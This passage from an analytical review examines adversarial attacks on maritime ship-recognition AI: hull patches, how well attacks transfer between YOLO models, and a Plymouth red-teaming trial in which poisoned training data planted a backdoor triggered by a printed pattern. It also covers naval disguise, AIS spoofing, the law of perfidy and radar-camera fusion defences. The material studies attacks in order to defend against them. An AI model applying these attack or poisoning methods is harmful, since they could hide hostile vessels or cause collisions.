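One possible reason is that FFI's classifiers could give only two answers, whereas a detector can also report nothing. According to *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025), YOLO has used a separate yes-or-no score for each class since its third version. Suppose such a detector gives a boat 0.90 for "hostile" and 0.02 for "fishing", and reports any score above 0.25. To hide the boat, a patch only has to push the "hostile" score below 0.25. To relabel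 it, the patch must also raise the "fishing" score more than twelvefold. Reifschneider's results fit this explanation, since the boats that lost their hostile label did not gain another.

But it cannot be the whole explanation. Reifschneider cites work by Shapira and colleagues, who used the same kind of attack to make a detector report a car as a bus. That detector could also have reported nothing, yet they claim success in more than 90% of both digital and physical trials.

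The size of the altered area may matter too. FFI's patterns filled areas that researchers had marked by hand on each ship. Reifschneider's single square on the lower hull typically covered an eighth of the box or less. A larger pattern can hide more of the features that identify the ship and add more evidence for a false label.

Image quality is another possible explanation. FFI used enthusiasts' photographs of frigates, while Reifschneider used pictures of small boats taken from shore, some barely above his 32-pixel minimum. A pattern on a small, blurred boat covers few pixels, which might be enough to lower a detector's confidence but not to make the boat look like something else.

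Reifschneider adds that his detectors were trained on few hostile boats. His collection also had few fishing boats, so the detectors may have learned little about the type that the patches were meant to imitate. Someone could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, for instance by training a two-class classifier on Reifschneider's pictures and attacking it with his patches.

### An unknown model and an unknown camera

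An attacker at sea will rarely know which model is behind the camera. Manasut and colleagues, mostly at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, ran the largest maritime test described here of whether attacks transfer between models. They trained 42 detectors, using six versions of YOLO on seven combinations of three public ship image datasets. They computed attacks with each detector and tried them on all 42, including the one used to compute them, which made 1,764 pairings.

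These attacks were meant to make the detector report ships that were not there. They changed each pixel of a picture by at most about 3% of the brightness range and did not use hull patches. The study also treated all vessel types as one class, so it could not measure whether an attack makes the detector mistake one type for another.

The attacks reduced the detectors' average precision by a mean of about 9% to 11%, depending on which version of YOLO produced them. When the attacker's model and the target shared no training images, the reduction was only about 2% to 7%. The difference was largest for attacks produced by models trained on ABOships, a dataset filmed from a sightseeing boat. These attacks reduced average precision by 13.5% across all targets, but by only 2.2% for targets not trained on ABOships.

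Manasut and colleagues conclude that the YOLO version makes no difference once shared pictures are excluded, but this conclusion is hard to rely on. They base it on 1,332 attacks, but by the design of the experiment, only 432 of the 1,764 attacks had no pictures in common. They give the figure of 432 themselves in a later comparison.

The small drops in average precision may also understate the nuisance to an operator. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its detections, so if real ships receive higher confidence scores than false ones, it can stay high even when many false ships appear on the screen.

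Another experiment suggests that secrecy protects a model much less. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) attacked a simple classifier of small everyday pictures. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had to collect separate training data and guessed the design wrongly still cut it to 18%. Blurring that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the accuracy only to 20%.

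The two results are compatible if the kind of training picture matters more than the exact design of the model. RAND's attacker learned from pictures much like the defender's, while the three ship collections differ in the size of the vessels, the backgrounds and the cameras. If this is right, a navy gains some protection by training on its own unpublished pictures rather than on the public collections that many developers share. The RAND team warns that its test was deliberately simple and that results will vary from case to case.

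RAND also considered having a navy keep spare models to replace any whose weights were stolen. To make the models independent, the navy would have to divide its training data among them, which would make each one weaker and easier to attack. The researchers judged that the method generally does more harm than good unless data are unlimited.

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an attack on a detector of military and civilian vehicles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. One faint pattern, computed from vehicles at 1,500 metres, cut average precision at the other distances by 89% on average. Random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1%.

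This does not show that a painted pattern would work at a distance. The researchers laid the pattern over the whole picture after the camera had recorded it, so it stayed equally sharp however far away the vehicle was. An attacker would have to get into the camera or its data link to do the same. The result at 4,500 metres also means little, because the detector found hardly anything at that distance even without an attack.

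The results of moving a pattern from one kind of recording to another are more relevant to a hull. The table shows how much each pattern reduced average precision.

| Pattern made for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The pattern made for visible light had almost no effect on infrared pictures. An infrared camera also may not record the colours of a painted pattern. A port that runs a separate detector on each camera would therefore probably still detect a boat whose patch worked only in visible light.

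### A printed pattern in front of an uncrewed boat

In every maritime study described so far, software added the pattern to the picture. Among these sources, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) comes closest to a sea trial. It applies red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, to an experimental uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. If the boat loses contact with its operator, a YOLO detector takes over. The boat stops if the detector detects any object ahead and otherwise continues, so hiding a ship from the detector could cause a collision.

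The researchers printed a pattern and displayed it on a real vessel. For safety, they tried the riskier attacks on a much smaller boat running the same software. The boat operated normally until the pattern came into view. Its software then misread the vessel, and the boat ran into it.

However, the trial tested a backdoor rather than an adversarial patch. The researchers had first tampered with the detector's training pictures so that it would learn to make a mistake whenever that pattern appeared. The trial shows that a printed pattern can remain recognisable to a boat's camera at sea, but not that a pattern can fool a detector nobody has tampered with.

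At sea, Walter and colleagues found that the position of the sun strongly affected the attack. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the detector's ordinary performance. Larger and more conspicuous patterns worked from farther away, but they are also easier for a person to notice. They give no success rates for any of these findings.

Water on the lens weakened this backdoor attack, whereas simulated spray strengthened Reifschneider's hiding patch. The two results are compatible, because a backdoor works only if the detector recognises the pattern, while a hiding patch only has to lower the detector's confidence that a boat is present.

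Walter and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch, but they added it to the picture digitally. The picture had difficult light, rain and waves, and the detector had found the vessel with a confidence of only 0.57 before the patch hid it. This single result is weak evidence that the patch would hide a vessel in clear view.

A separate network trained to defend against the backdoor caught 71% of the poisoned training pictures, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. That is good enough to warn a developer that something is wrong, but it misses too many poisoned pictures for the developer to trust the ones it didn't flag.

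### Whether the attack is worth the trouble

The RAND study is the main sceptical account. Its researchers acknowledge that physical attacks can work, citing a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a model classify it as a rifle. But they complain that thousands of papers propose attacks without assessing whether anyone could carry them out. They conclude that attacks meant to hide objects from the US military pose less risk than academic research implies.

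They argue in part that an enemy who can alter the pixels inside a military network can do worse things there than fool a detector, so the realistic attack is a physical one. A physical attack requires knowledge of the model, which the enemy has to steal or guess. Even then, combining several kinds of sensor may reveal the object, and the enemy often has cheaper ways to hide it.

Walter and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to alter their boat's camera feed digitally, because an intruder with that much access could probably take control of the boat by simpler means. But they call a physical patch "one of the most likely attacks" on the boat, since an attacker can make one without access to the model and then only has to place it where the camera will record it.

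Much of this disagreement comes from the different systems each group had in mind. RAND imagined a force with cameras, radar imaging and intercepted signals. The Plymouth detector relied on one camera, had no defence against such attacks and could steer the boat without a person. A patch that hides a ship in a fifth of pictures is much more dangerous to the Plymouth system than to the force RAND imagined.

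People in the RAND scenario review only the objects that the software reports, because they have no time to examine everything. This is a weakness, because they never see an object that the software misses, and protection then depends on the other sensors.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND also argue that defenders can recover quickly. They compare the contest between attackers and defenders to the one over radar in the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and countered a new trick sooner gained the advantage. They expect a military that knows about an attack to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and only hours to install new software. A ship's owner would then have to repaint the hull. But someone must first notice the attack, and the researchers concede that this may depend on luck.

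Other assessments are divided. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately, and gives the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. The example applies poorly to ships, because a stop sign is flat, stationary and looks the same everywhere, and the car reads it from close by.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) takes a view closer to RAND's. It warns that academic attacks may fail in practice and that an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often easier if the attacker can get into the network. A navy's intelligence service might manage that, but a smuggler probably could not and would have to rely on paint.

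The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, treats attacks on AI as high-consequence and calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, of them. Cyber defence cannot prevent an attacker from painting a patch on a boat, but it can keep a model's weights secret. Reifschneider's figures give this advice some support for ships, since his patches did worst against the detector whose architecture the attacker did not have.

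RAND's point about cheaper methods is harder to rebut, at least when the attacker wants a false label. In Reifschneider's tests, even attacks made with complete knowledge of the detector did not produce one. Rebuilding a hull to resemble a fishing boat could produce a false label, and it could also deceive a human lookout.

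## Disguise that needs no knowledge of the model, and its legal limits

Crews disguised ships long before recognition models existed, and their methods require no knowledge of a model. During the American War of Independence, the privateer Jonathan Haraden hid his ship's guns behind painted canvas so that it looked like a slow merchant ship. When a much faster British privateer came close, Haraden pulled the canvas away, fired a full broadside and captured the British ship. An image classifier would probably also have identified Haraden's ship as a merchant ship, because the guns were out of sight.

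The US Navy's *Supplement to second revision of Ships-2* (1943), a set of painting instructions, distinguished three aims of camouflage. Shades that matched the sea and sky were meant to shorten the range at which a lookout could first see a ship. Patterns that falsified the ship's structure were meant to delay recognition. False perspective was meant to mislead the enemy about the ship's heading and so reduce hits after the ship had been found. A modern detector can also miss a ship or give it the wrong type, but a wrong heading doesn't change the label.

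### Dazzle paint and Q-ships

Dazzle paint, the best-known ship camouflage, was meant mainly to make the enemy misjudge a ship's course. The British marine artist Norman Wilkinson promoted it in 1917, when U-boats were sinking many merchant ships. A submarine commander had to choose a firing position in advance, and Wilkinson hoped that stripes and broken lines would make the commander choose badly. More than 4,000 British merchant ships and about 400 naval vessels were painted this way. Each had its own pattern, so that commanders could not learn to recognise a class of ship by its stripes.

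It is still unclear how well dazzle worked. In 1918 the Admiralty compared the losses of dazzle and plain ships without reaching a firm conclusion. U-boats attacked dazzle ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%. Among ships struck by torpedoes, 43% of the dazzle ships and 54% of the plain ones sank. Size may explain the lower sinking rate, because 38% of the dazzle ships were over 5,000 tons, compared with 13% of the plain ships, and a large ship may survive a hit that would sink a small one.

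In 2025 Tim Meese and Samantha Strong of Aston University repeated a 1920 experiment on how people judge the heading of painted model ships. They found that dazzle twists the apparent heading, but only slightly. The horizon causes a much stronger illusion, in which a distant ship seems to travel along the horizon even when its true course points 25 degrees towards or away from the observer. Wartime crews may therefore have credited the paint with errors that had another cause. FFI's control patterns guarded against this kind of mistake.

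Q-ships, by contrast, were disguised as another type of ship. These heavily armed vessels posed as merchantmen, with guns hidden in crates and sometimes a false funnel or superstructure. A U-boat commander who believed the disguise came within range of the guns. Germany used the same idea against merchant shipping. In 1915 and 1916, its converted freighters slipped through the British blockade with hidden weapons and attacked ships as far away as the South Atlantic.

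Q-ships were military ships meant to pass as civilian. FFI wanted the same mistake made about its frigates, but adversarial camouflage is designed to fool a particular model. A disguise that fools people can also confuse the owner's own side. The US Navy once tried paint schemes that made cruisers resemble destroyers, then dropped them because they confused ships sailing in formation. A computed pattern would not confuse friendly lookouts in this way, though it might still fool friendly software.

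### Russian warships that looked shorter

In June 2023, observers in Sevastopol saw the Russian frigate Admiral Essen with black or very dark paint on its bow and stern. The dark ends blend into dark water, so the ship looks shorter. H I Sutton's *Russian Navy's New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships* lists seven Black Sea warships that had such paint by 9 July. Five carry Kalibr cruise missiles, and the other two are an anti-submarine corvette and a minesweeper.

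The position of the paint suggests whom the navy wanted to mislead. On the Admiral Essen it covered the sides and the foredeck but not the helicopter deck at the stern, so it would work best from sea level. Sutton therefore thinks it was meant to mislead the operators of Ukrainian explosive boats, who choose a target through a camera. Other ships also had large dark areas on their decks, probably to disguise them in satellite images.

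Sutton also suspected the paint could be more effective against software, because the programs he had seen rely heavily on a ship's length. Suppose dark paint hides 15 metres at each end of a 125-metre frigate. The European optical satellites of Sentinel-2 produce images with pixels of ten metres at best, so the frigate would shrink from about twelve pixels to nine or ten. Software that sorts warships by length alone might then classify it as a corvette.

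A corvette is a warship, so this error would leave the ship classified as military. It could still matter to Ukraine, because a planner looking for the missile carriers needs to know which warship is in port.

After examining a Sentinel-2 image of the port of Novorossiysk, Sutton called the paint "moderately effective" and thought it might lead to misidentification. He did not expect it to fool experienced analysts with sharp images. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* predicts that the paint will slow analysts down and make them less certain. Both assessments are informed opinions based on a few pictures, and neither article reports how many ships a person or a program misidentified.

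The Polish company SATIM proposed radar as a solution, since dark paint should not affect it. According to Naval News, SATIM demonstrated that its software could identify the relevant ship classes in a SAR image of Sevastopol, including ships that other sources had shown to be camouflaged. The company claims an accuracy of over 90%.

That claim is SATIM's own, and the article does not report which ships the figure covers or how many the software got wrong. The basic result is still plausible because the paint was invisible to radar, but for the same reason, the result does not show that the software can resist deception aimed at radar.

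In 2022 Russia placed barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges to disrupt satellite radar images, and observers generally agree that this failed. The barges are the nearest real counterpart to the reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues simulated on vehicles. But the barges were meant to clutter an image, while the simulated reflectors were arranged to change a classifier's output, so the barges' failure is weak evidence that the simulated reflectors would also fail.

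By 19 July the Admiral Essen no longer appeared to have its paint, and a rescue ship had been painted. Sutton gives no reason for either change. The navy may have decided the paint was useless on the frigate, or it may have been experimenting.

### Explosive boats that pass for fishing craft

A small boat is easier to disguise than a frigate. According to Reifschneider, the early Houthi attack boats were mostly patrol boats fitted with a warhead, and later attacks also used purpose-built hulls and fishing vessels. The fishing vessels look like those that work the same coast. Some attack boats carried dummies, which could make an uncrewed boat look like a crewed fishing craft.

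Reifschneider takes these cases from earlier accounts. The cases show that attackers used such boats, but not that a camera system or a lookout mistook one for a fishing boat and held back as a result.

His experiments also did not measure how often a physical disguise works. He tested the hull patches on detectors, but for physical disguise he assumed that the camera had already given the boat a harmless label, and then tested whether a second check could catch the error.

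That assumption is safe for a real fishing boat with explosives below deck. It is weaker for an attack boat disguised as a yacht, since details of the original hull may still show. Large warships are even harder to disguise. In the age of sail, merchant ships often carried cannon and looked much like warships, but a modern frigate has a slim grey hull, visible weapons and masts full of sensors, and hiding these would take far more than paint.

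An armed merchant ship is easier to disguise as a civilian vessel than a warship is. The Chinese container ship that appeared with missile launchers on deck in 2025 already had a cargo ship's hull, and could have hidden its weapons by covering them.

### False and missing transponder signals

A ship can disguise the data it broadcasts as well as its appearance. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* separates "going dark" (switching off AIS) from spoofing (sending false information). A spoofing ship may broadcast a false identity all the time, switch identities only for certain activities, or report a false position.

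Someone can also falsify another ship's signal. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* calls this hijacking and describes how the researcher Mario Balduzzi made an American ship, the Eleanor Gordon, appear in the middle of Dallas. This didn't require repainting the ship, and its crew might not have known.

An observer can infer less from a warship's silence on AIS than from a tanker's, because military vessels have never had to broadcast their positions. Bergman (2021) explains that many do so anyway in busy shipping lanes, on exercises or near ports. The US Navy began using AIS more in heavy traffic after two serious collisions in 2017. Even when they broadcast, warships usually withhold their names and appear under a general description such as "Netherlands Warship". A navy that wants its frigate to pass as a cargo ship on AIS therefore has to transmit a false identity, because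 silence would not indicate what type of ship it is.

The clearest recent naval case involved false positions. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. It is not publicly known who created the tracks.

A few days later the Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces confronted it. An analyst who had trusted the earlier track might have believed that NATO ships had already made a more provocative approach. The case is unusually well documented because the webcams supplied evidence independent of AIS. But the false track changed only the warships' location and still labelled them as warships, so the case is not evidence that a navy has passed off a frigate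 as a merchant ship.

Other cases are less certain. Russian convoys serving Syria may have used several methods together, according to Boerstling, Pili and Kessler in *Russia's "Syria Express" Convoys May Be Combining Multiple AIS Tricks*.

False broadcasts can also damage recognition models indirectly, because the labels on SAR training images often come from AIS. If a naval vessel posed as a cargo ship for months, its radar image could enter a training collection labelled "cargo". One mislabelled ship would hardly affect a collection of thousands of freighters, but warships are so scarce in these data that mislabelling a few could matter.

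### What the law of naval warfare allows

The law of war permits ruses but forbids perfidy. A ruse, such as camouflage or false intelligence, misleads the enemy without breaking any legal rule. Perfidy abuses the law's protections, for instance when soldiers raise a white flag and then shoot those who come to accept their surrender.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary through perfidy. Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting an adversary's confidence that the law requires protection, intending to betray that confidence. The text reproduced by the law firm McGarr Solicitors lists "the feigning of civilian, non-combatant status" as an example.

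On land this rules out fighting in civilian clothes to deceive the enemy. The rule is different at sea because Article 39 leaves the older law on naval flags unchanged. Opinio Juris' *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines* (2025) traces the difference to a separate legal tradition, in which navies could also capture privately owned enemy merchant ships. A common explanation is that a surface warship in open water lacks the hills and trees that soldiers can use for cover, so it can hide only by disguising its appearance.

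The most detailed rules are in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). Many of its rules reflect customary law, which binds states, but the manual itself is not a treaty and is not binding. The table applies the manual's main rules on disguise.

| Disguise | Before an attack | While launching an attack |
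|---|---|---|
| Warship under a false flag | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Warship posing as an ordinary cargo ship | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Warship posing as a hospital ship or other specially protected vessel | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Military aircraft posing as civilian or neutral | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Warships may never imitate hospital ships, small coastal rescue craft or medical transports. The ban also covers vessels on humanitarian missions, passenger ships with civilians aboard, vessels under United Nations protection, vessels with an agreed safe conduct, vessels entitled to display the red cross or red crescent, and ships carrying specially protected cultural property. It does not cover ordinary cargo ships or fishing boats, although the manual elsewhere exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack.

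One reason for leaving out cargo ships may be that they have less protection that a disguised warship could abuse. An enemy can stop and search them, capture them in some circumstances, and attack them if they carry troops or supply warships. A hospital ship must be able to rely on the enemy not to attack it. If warships could pose as hospital ships even while sailing home, their enemies would have reason to doubt every real one.

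A warship that may lawfully fly a false flag must lower it before attacking. The German raider Kormoran shows how much this timing can matter. In November 1941, disguised as a merchant ship, it sank the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney, which had come close enough to lose the advantage of its longer range. Some people argued that only perfidy, such as a false surrender or a feigned emergency, could explain why the cruiser had come so close. A 2009 Australian inquiry rejected their theories in about 34 pages.

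The Oxford Manual of 1913 listed false flags among forbidden methods. The ICRC, writing about the San Remo rule, calls the ban on attacking under a false flag "a throw-back to earlier methods of combat between warships".

The rule fits missiles poorly, because a frigate that fires at a ship beyond the horizon can raise its true flag without anyone on the target seeing it. If the frigate has been broadcasting a cargo ship's identity on AIS, it has to stop before firing, since otherwise it would launch the attack while feigning civilian status. The law is less clear on whether it must also broadcast its true identity. Some lawyers read the exception in Article 39 as covering only flags, which would leave false AIS signals with no special permission. Separately, international radio rules prohibit stations from sending false or misleading signals.

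Deceptive lights and sounds raise similar disputes. Lee (2022) notes that the US Navy's legal handbook lists deceptive lighting among lawful ruses, while one commentator calls its use in an attack perfidy. A warship lit like a fishing boat, like one with a false transponder signal, has to end the deception before it opens fire. A submarine that imitates the sound of a neutral one cannot show its true flag underwater, and there is no established practice for what it should do instead.

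The 2023 edition of the *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* also recognised a warship's right to use a false flag. The US Naval War College published the second edition in 2025 to restate the existing law for commanders. In the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), James Kraska, one of the original authors, reports no major doctrinal differences between the two editions.

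However, the new edition treats the expendable explosive boats used in the war between Russia and Ukraine as weapons, not warships. The San Remo rule on false flags covers warships and auxiliaries, so it may not apply directly to such a boat, but the general ban on perfidy has no such limit. If an explosive boat poses as a fishing boat until it hits a naval vessel and kills sailors, those who sent it have feigned civilian status throughout the attack. That is a much clearer case of perfidy than a disguised frigate sailing past an enemy without harming anyone.

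These rules are harder to apply to the Houthi attacks on merchant ships. The Houthis are an armed group, while Additional Protocol I mainly governs wars between states, and a merchant crew is not an "adversary" in the ordinary sense. But the San Remo Manual forbids attacks on neutral merchant ships, whether or not the attacking boat is disguised, unless the ships have done something to lose their protection, such as acting as auxiliaries to the enemy's forces.

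### When only the machine is misled

None of these rules was written with recognition software in mind. Suppose a frigate carries a computed pattern, flies its own flag and has its guns in plain view. Any sailor would see a warship, but the enemy's classifier labels it a civilian ship, so an unattended missile battery does not fire. The frigate then sinks a patrol boat with its crew aboard.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that existing law forbids this kind of deliberate deception. They set four conditions: one system simulates protected status, it aims the deception at the other side's recognition system, that system holds back as the law requires, and the attacker exploits this to harm people. They do not require that a person be fooled. If software suppresses a lawful attack because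 it has classified a target as protected, that counts as relying on the false signal.

Their main reason is that the rule exists to protect the signals that make restraint possible. Suppose one navy programs its weapons to spare every ship classified as civilian, and another programs them to ignore the label. If fooling the software were lawful, the careful navy would be easier to attack, and both would have reason not to trust the label. Real fishing crews would then lose some of the protection it gives them.

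The paper also addresses adversarial inputs directly. It argues that engineering an input so that a classifier treats a target as protected, and then exploiting that treatment, resembles displaying a false emblem. Its main example, a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, is an easier case than the patterned frigate because a person who received those codes might also have believed them.

The wording of Article 37 supports a narrower reading. It refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to leading "him to believe" something, and a classifier has no beliefs. Price (2020), in an article for the Harvard National Security Journal, defends a "requirement for human confidence". He accepts that perfidy can occur without a recognised emblem, since civilians have legal protection without wearing one. On this reading, the frigate's pattern could be perfidious even without any civilian marking, but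 only if it deceived a person.

A group of experts studying how the law applies to cyber warfare split over whether it would be perfidy to kill enemy officials by exploiting security flaws in their pacemakers. The case is similar to that of the frigate because the attacker causes a death by deceiving a machine.

Kwik had earlier left the question open in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), asking whether it matters that a commander reads the software's output before deciding. An automated missile battery may have nobody to deceive, whereas an officer whose display shows "cargo ship" forms a false belief even without seeing the camera image. The narrower reading could therefore count only the deception of the officer as perfidy. That result is awkward because, even though its sailors would die in either case, a navy would lose legal protection by automating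 the decision.

Kwik also points out that attackers may not know why their method works, because they can see that the enemy holds fire but cannot see the label. Without access to the enemy's model, they may be unable to tell suppression from relabelling. Suppression, in which a patch stops a detector from reporting a ship, resembles ordinary camouflage because the enemy does not spare the ship out of respect for civilian status. Relabelling, in which a pattern produces the label "cargo ship", does invite that respect.

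Even on the broader reading, the patterned frigate would not commit perfidy just by sailing past the battery. Naval law lets a warship pose as a merchant ship until it attacks, and Article 37 applies only when someone is killed, injured or captured. The problem arises when the frigate opens fire, because its crew can change a flag in a minute but cannot remove paint from the hull. Q-ships are a partial precedent, since they raised their true ensign before firing but often kept false merchant names on their hulls. An enemy sailor could recognize that ensign, but it is not an effective warning when a classifier still labels the ship "civilian" with the true flag in full view.

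A pattern that makes a civilian vessel look military raises a different legal problem. Kwik imagines an army handing out figurines that make the enemy's automatic guns mistake villagers for armed soldiers. He argues that if the army intends the villagers to die, distributing the figurines is itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns. The same reasoning would apply to planting a pattern on a trawler so that a navy's software fires on it, even though the weapon's operator also has a duty to verify the target.

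In all these cases, whether the deception is lawful depends heavily on intent, which may be hard to prove. White and colleagues expect that investigators will need access to the deceiving system and to the choices its designers made. A computed pattern may leave better evidence than grey paint, because the files that produced it record what it was meant to achieve. A file that instructs software to raise the score for "hospital ship" would be hard to explain away. FFI's method would leave a more ambiguous record because it was designed only to lower the score for "military", so a designer could claim to have wanted only to hide a warship.

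## Checking the camera against radar, transponders and motion

Paint and disguise change how a ship looks, and a false AIS broadcast changes its stated identity or position, but neither alters the position and speed that a coastal radar measures. If a defender compares the camera with the radar, an attack boat that looks like a trawler also has to move like one for as long as the radar tracks it.

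The comparison helps only if the attacker does not control both sides. Reifschneider points out that some methods for finding suspicious ships take the ship's type and its movements from the same AIS messages, so an attacker who controls the transponder can make the two agree.

### Why an extra sensor is not enough by itself

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors. A common method is to feed all the data into a single neural network and let training determine how much weight each sensor gets. Deceiving one sensor is often enough to make the network's output wrong, even when two others are undisturbed.

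In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a detector for self-driving cars with three inputs: camera pictures, distances from a laser scanner and distances estimated from a pair of cameras. When they altered only the camera pictures, average precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 14.3%. A computed change to one input can therefore outweigh correct evidence from the other two.

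They addressed this by adding a second network that learns to spot which input disagrees with the others, so that the detector can rely less on that input. Average precision was then 90.6% without an attack and 85.1% when the camera was attacked. The test was fairly strict because the attacker knew about the defence, but the attacks were digital and affected only one input at a time.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) simulated eight disturbances of the camera image and three of the radar data. They concluded that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness" and recommended checking whether the camera and radar data are consistent.

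An attacked sensor is easier to identify when the sensors record much of the same information. In the driving test by Yang and colleagues, the second network recognised an attack on the camera 93.5% of the time. In a test on kitchen videos, where picture, movement and sound have less in common, it did so only 73.4% of the time. A ship's camera picture and radar track also have little in common for identifying the ship's type, because the track does not contain it. The track can be used to check the ship's position, but checking the camera's label requires a known link between a ship's type and its size or movement.

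An attacker may also try to deceive several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes driving research in which a single object misled both a camera and a laser scanner, and a later study that also attacked radar.

### The presence check, step by step

A presence check tests only whether the camera and the radar both detect a vessel in the same place. For each radar track, the system calculates where a contact at that bearing and distance should appear in the camera image. If the contact should be visible to the camera but the camera's detector finds nothing there, the system raises an alarm.

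*NavEYE* (2026), a recognition system for ships with automated navigation, includes the matching step required to check camera images against radar and transponder data. It merges AIS and radar data into joint tracks, pairs each track with a ship in the video by bearing and distance, and attaches the ship's identity, position, speed and course to the picture.

The table shows what a presence check does when a hostile boat approaches.

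| Situation | Radar | Camera | Presence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | Tracks the boat | Reports a hostile boat | No alarm, but the camera has already given a warning |
| Suppression | Tracks the boat | Reports nothing | Alarm |
| Relabelling or physical disguise | Tracks the boat | Reports a fishing boat | No alarm |
| Suppression, and the radar misses the boat | No track | Reports nothing | No alarm |

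Reifschneider assumed a working presence check and did not measure how well one performs, so its real error rate is unknown.

Matching radar contacts to boats in the image is one likely source of error. The hypothetical shore camera from the discussion of hull patches has 384 pixels per degree. If the radar's bearing is wrong by half a degree, the system looks for the boat 192 pixels from its true position, which is about 17 metres at a distance of two kilometres. In a crowded harbour, another boat could be at that spot, and the system could mistake it for the hidden one and raise no alarm.

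Ordinary misses can also cause false alarms. If Reifschneider's detectors missed harmless boats as often as undisguised hostile ones, in 4% to 9% of pictures, a check that raised an alarm after every miss would go off constantly. The check could instead wait for three misses in a row. If misses were independent, that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand sets of three pictures (0.09³ ≈ 0.0007). But haze and glare last for many pictures, so misses tend to cluster and the true rate would be higher.

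The radar also has to find the boat, and Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* why this can be difficult. Some boats reflect little of the radar signal, waves also produce echoes, and the echoes of two boats close together can merge. Ordinary tracking software discards every echo below a set strength, which may include a small boat's.

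The researchers tested a remedy on real radar data from the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. They used ordinary tracking for strong echoes, such as those from ferries and cargo ships. For weak echoes, they used a slower method that combines the unfiltered signal over time, so it can track a vessel whose echo is too faint to detect in a single sweep. They report that the combination tracked vessels reliably across a large area in real time. A port that relies on a presence check against small boats would benefit from a similar combination, but a frigate's echo is usually strong enough for ordinary tracking.

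### Fusing camera, radar and AIS off Plymouth

In a 2025 case study, Walter and colleagues compared the camera view, radar screen and AIS display of Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates. They recorded all three over several days between 2022 and 2024 and used a separate YOLO detector to look for contacts on each.

The system then ran three checks on every contact: whether the other sources also showed it, whether the positions agreed, and whether the size stated on AIS fitted the size of the radar echo. Each check raised or lowered the contact's confidence by an amount that the developer had chosen:

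final confidence = initial confidence ± a₁ ± a₂ ± a₃, kept between 0 and 1

Suppose a false AIS message reports a tanker, the detector gives it a confidence of 0.7, and each check adds 0.3 if passed or subtracts 0.3 if failed. With no matching radar echo or camera image, the contact fails all three checks and its confidence falls to 0. If a buoy lies at the stated position, the contact may pass the first two checks and fail only the one on size. The penalty for a wrong size then has to be large enough that the two passes don't cancel it out.

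The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the confidence and the truth. A ship that does not exist should get a confidence of 0, so a confidence of 0.7 gives an error of 0.49. The table shows the average errors, and lower is better.

| Test | Detectors alone | With the three checks | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | None |
| Altered images of the displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
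| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | None |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | None |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | None |

The patches made the camera's detector report objects that were not there. Neither radar nor AIS confirmed them, so the system gave them no confidence. Adversarial training barely helped against the same patches.

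The checks also removed the whole error from one false signal, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 100%" against spoofing. They removed only about 20% of the error with three false signals and about 29% with five. Walter and colleagues suggest that more false signals give the system more information to check, but that does not explain why it did so much better against one. The reason could be that several false signals appear to confirm one another.

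The attack on the display images was meant to create false AIS and radar contacts at the same time. The checks cut the error by 35%. JPEG compression cut it by 61%, although its results varied more from scene to scene. The researchers warn that compression can also erase distant ships, which appear small.

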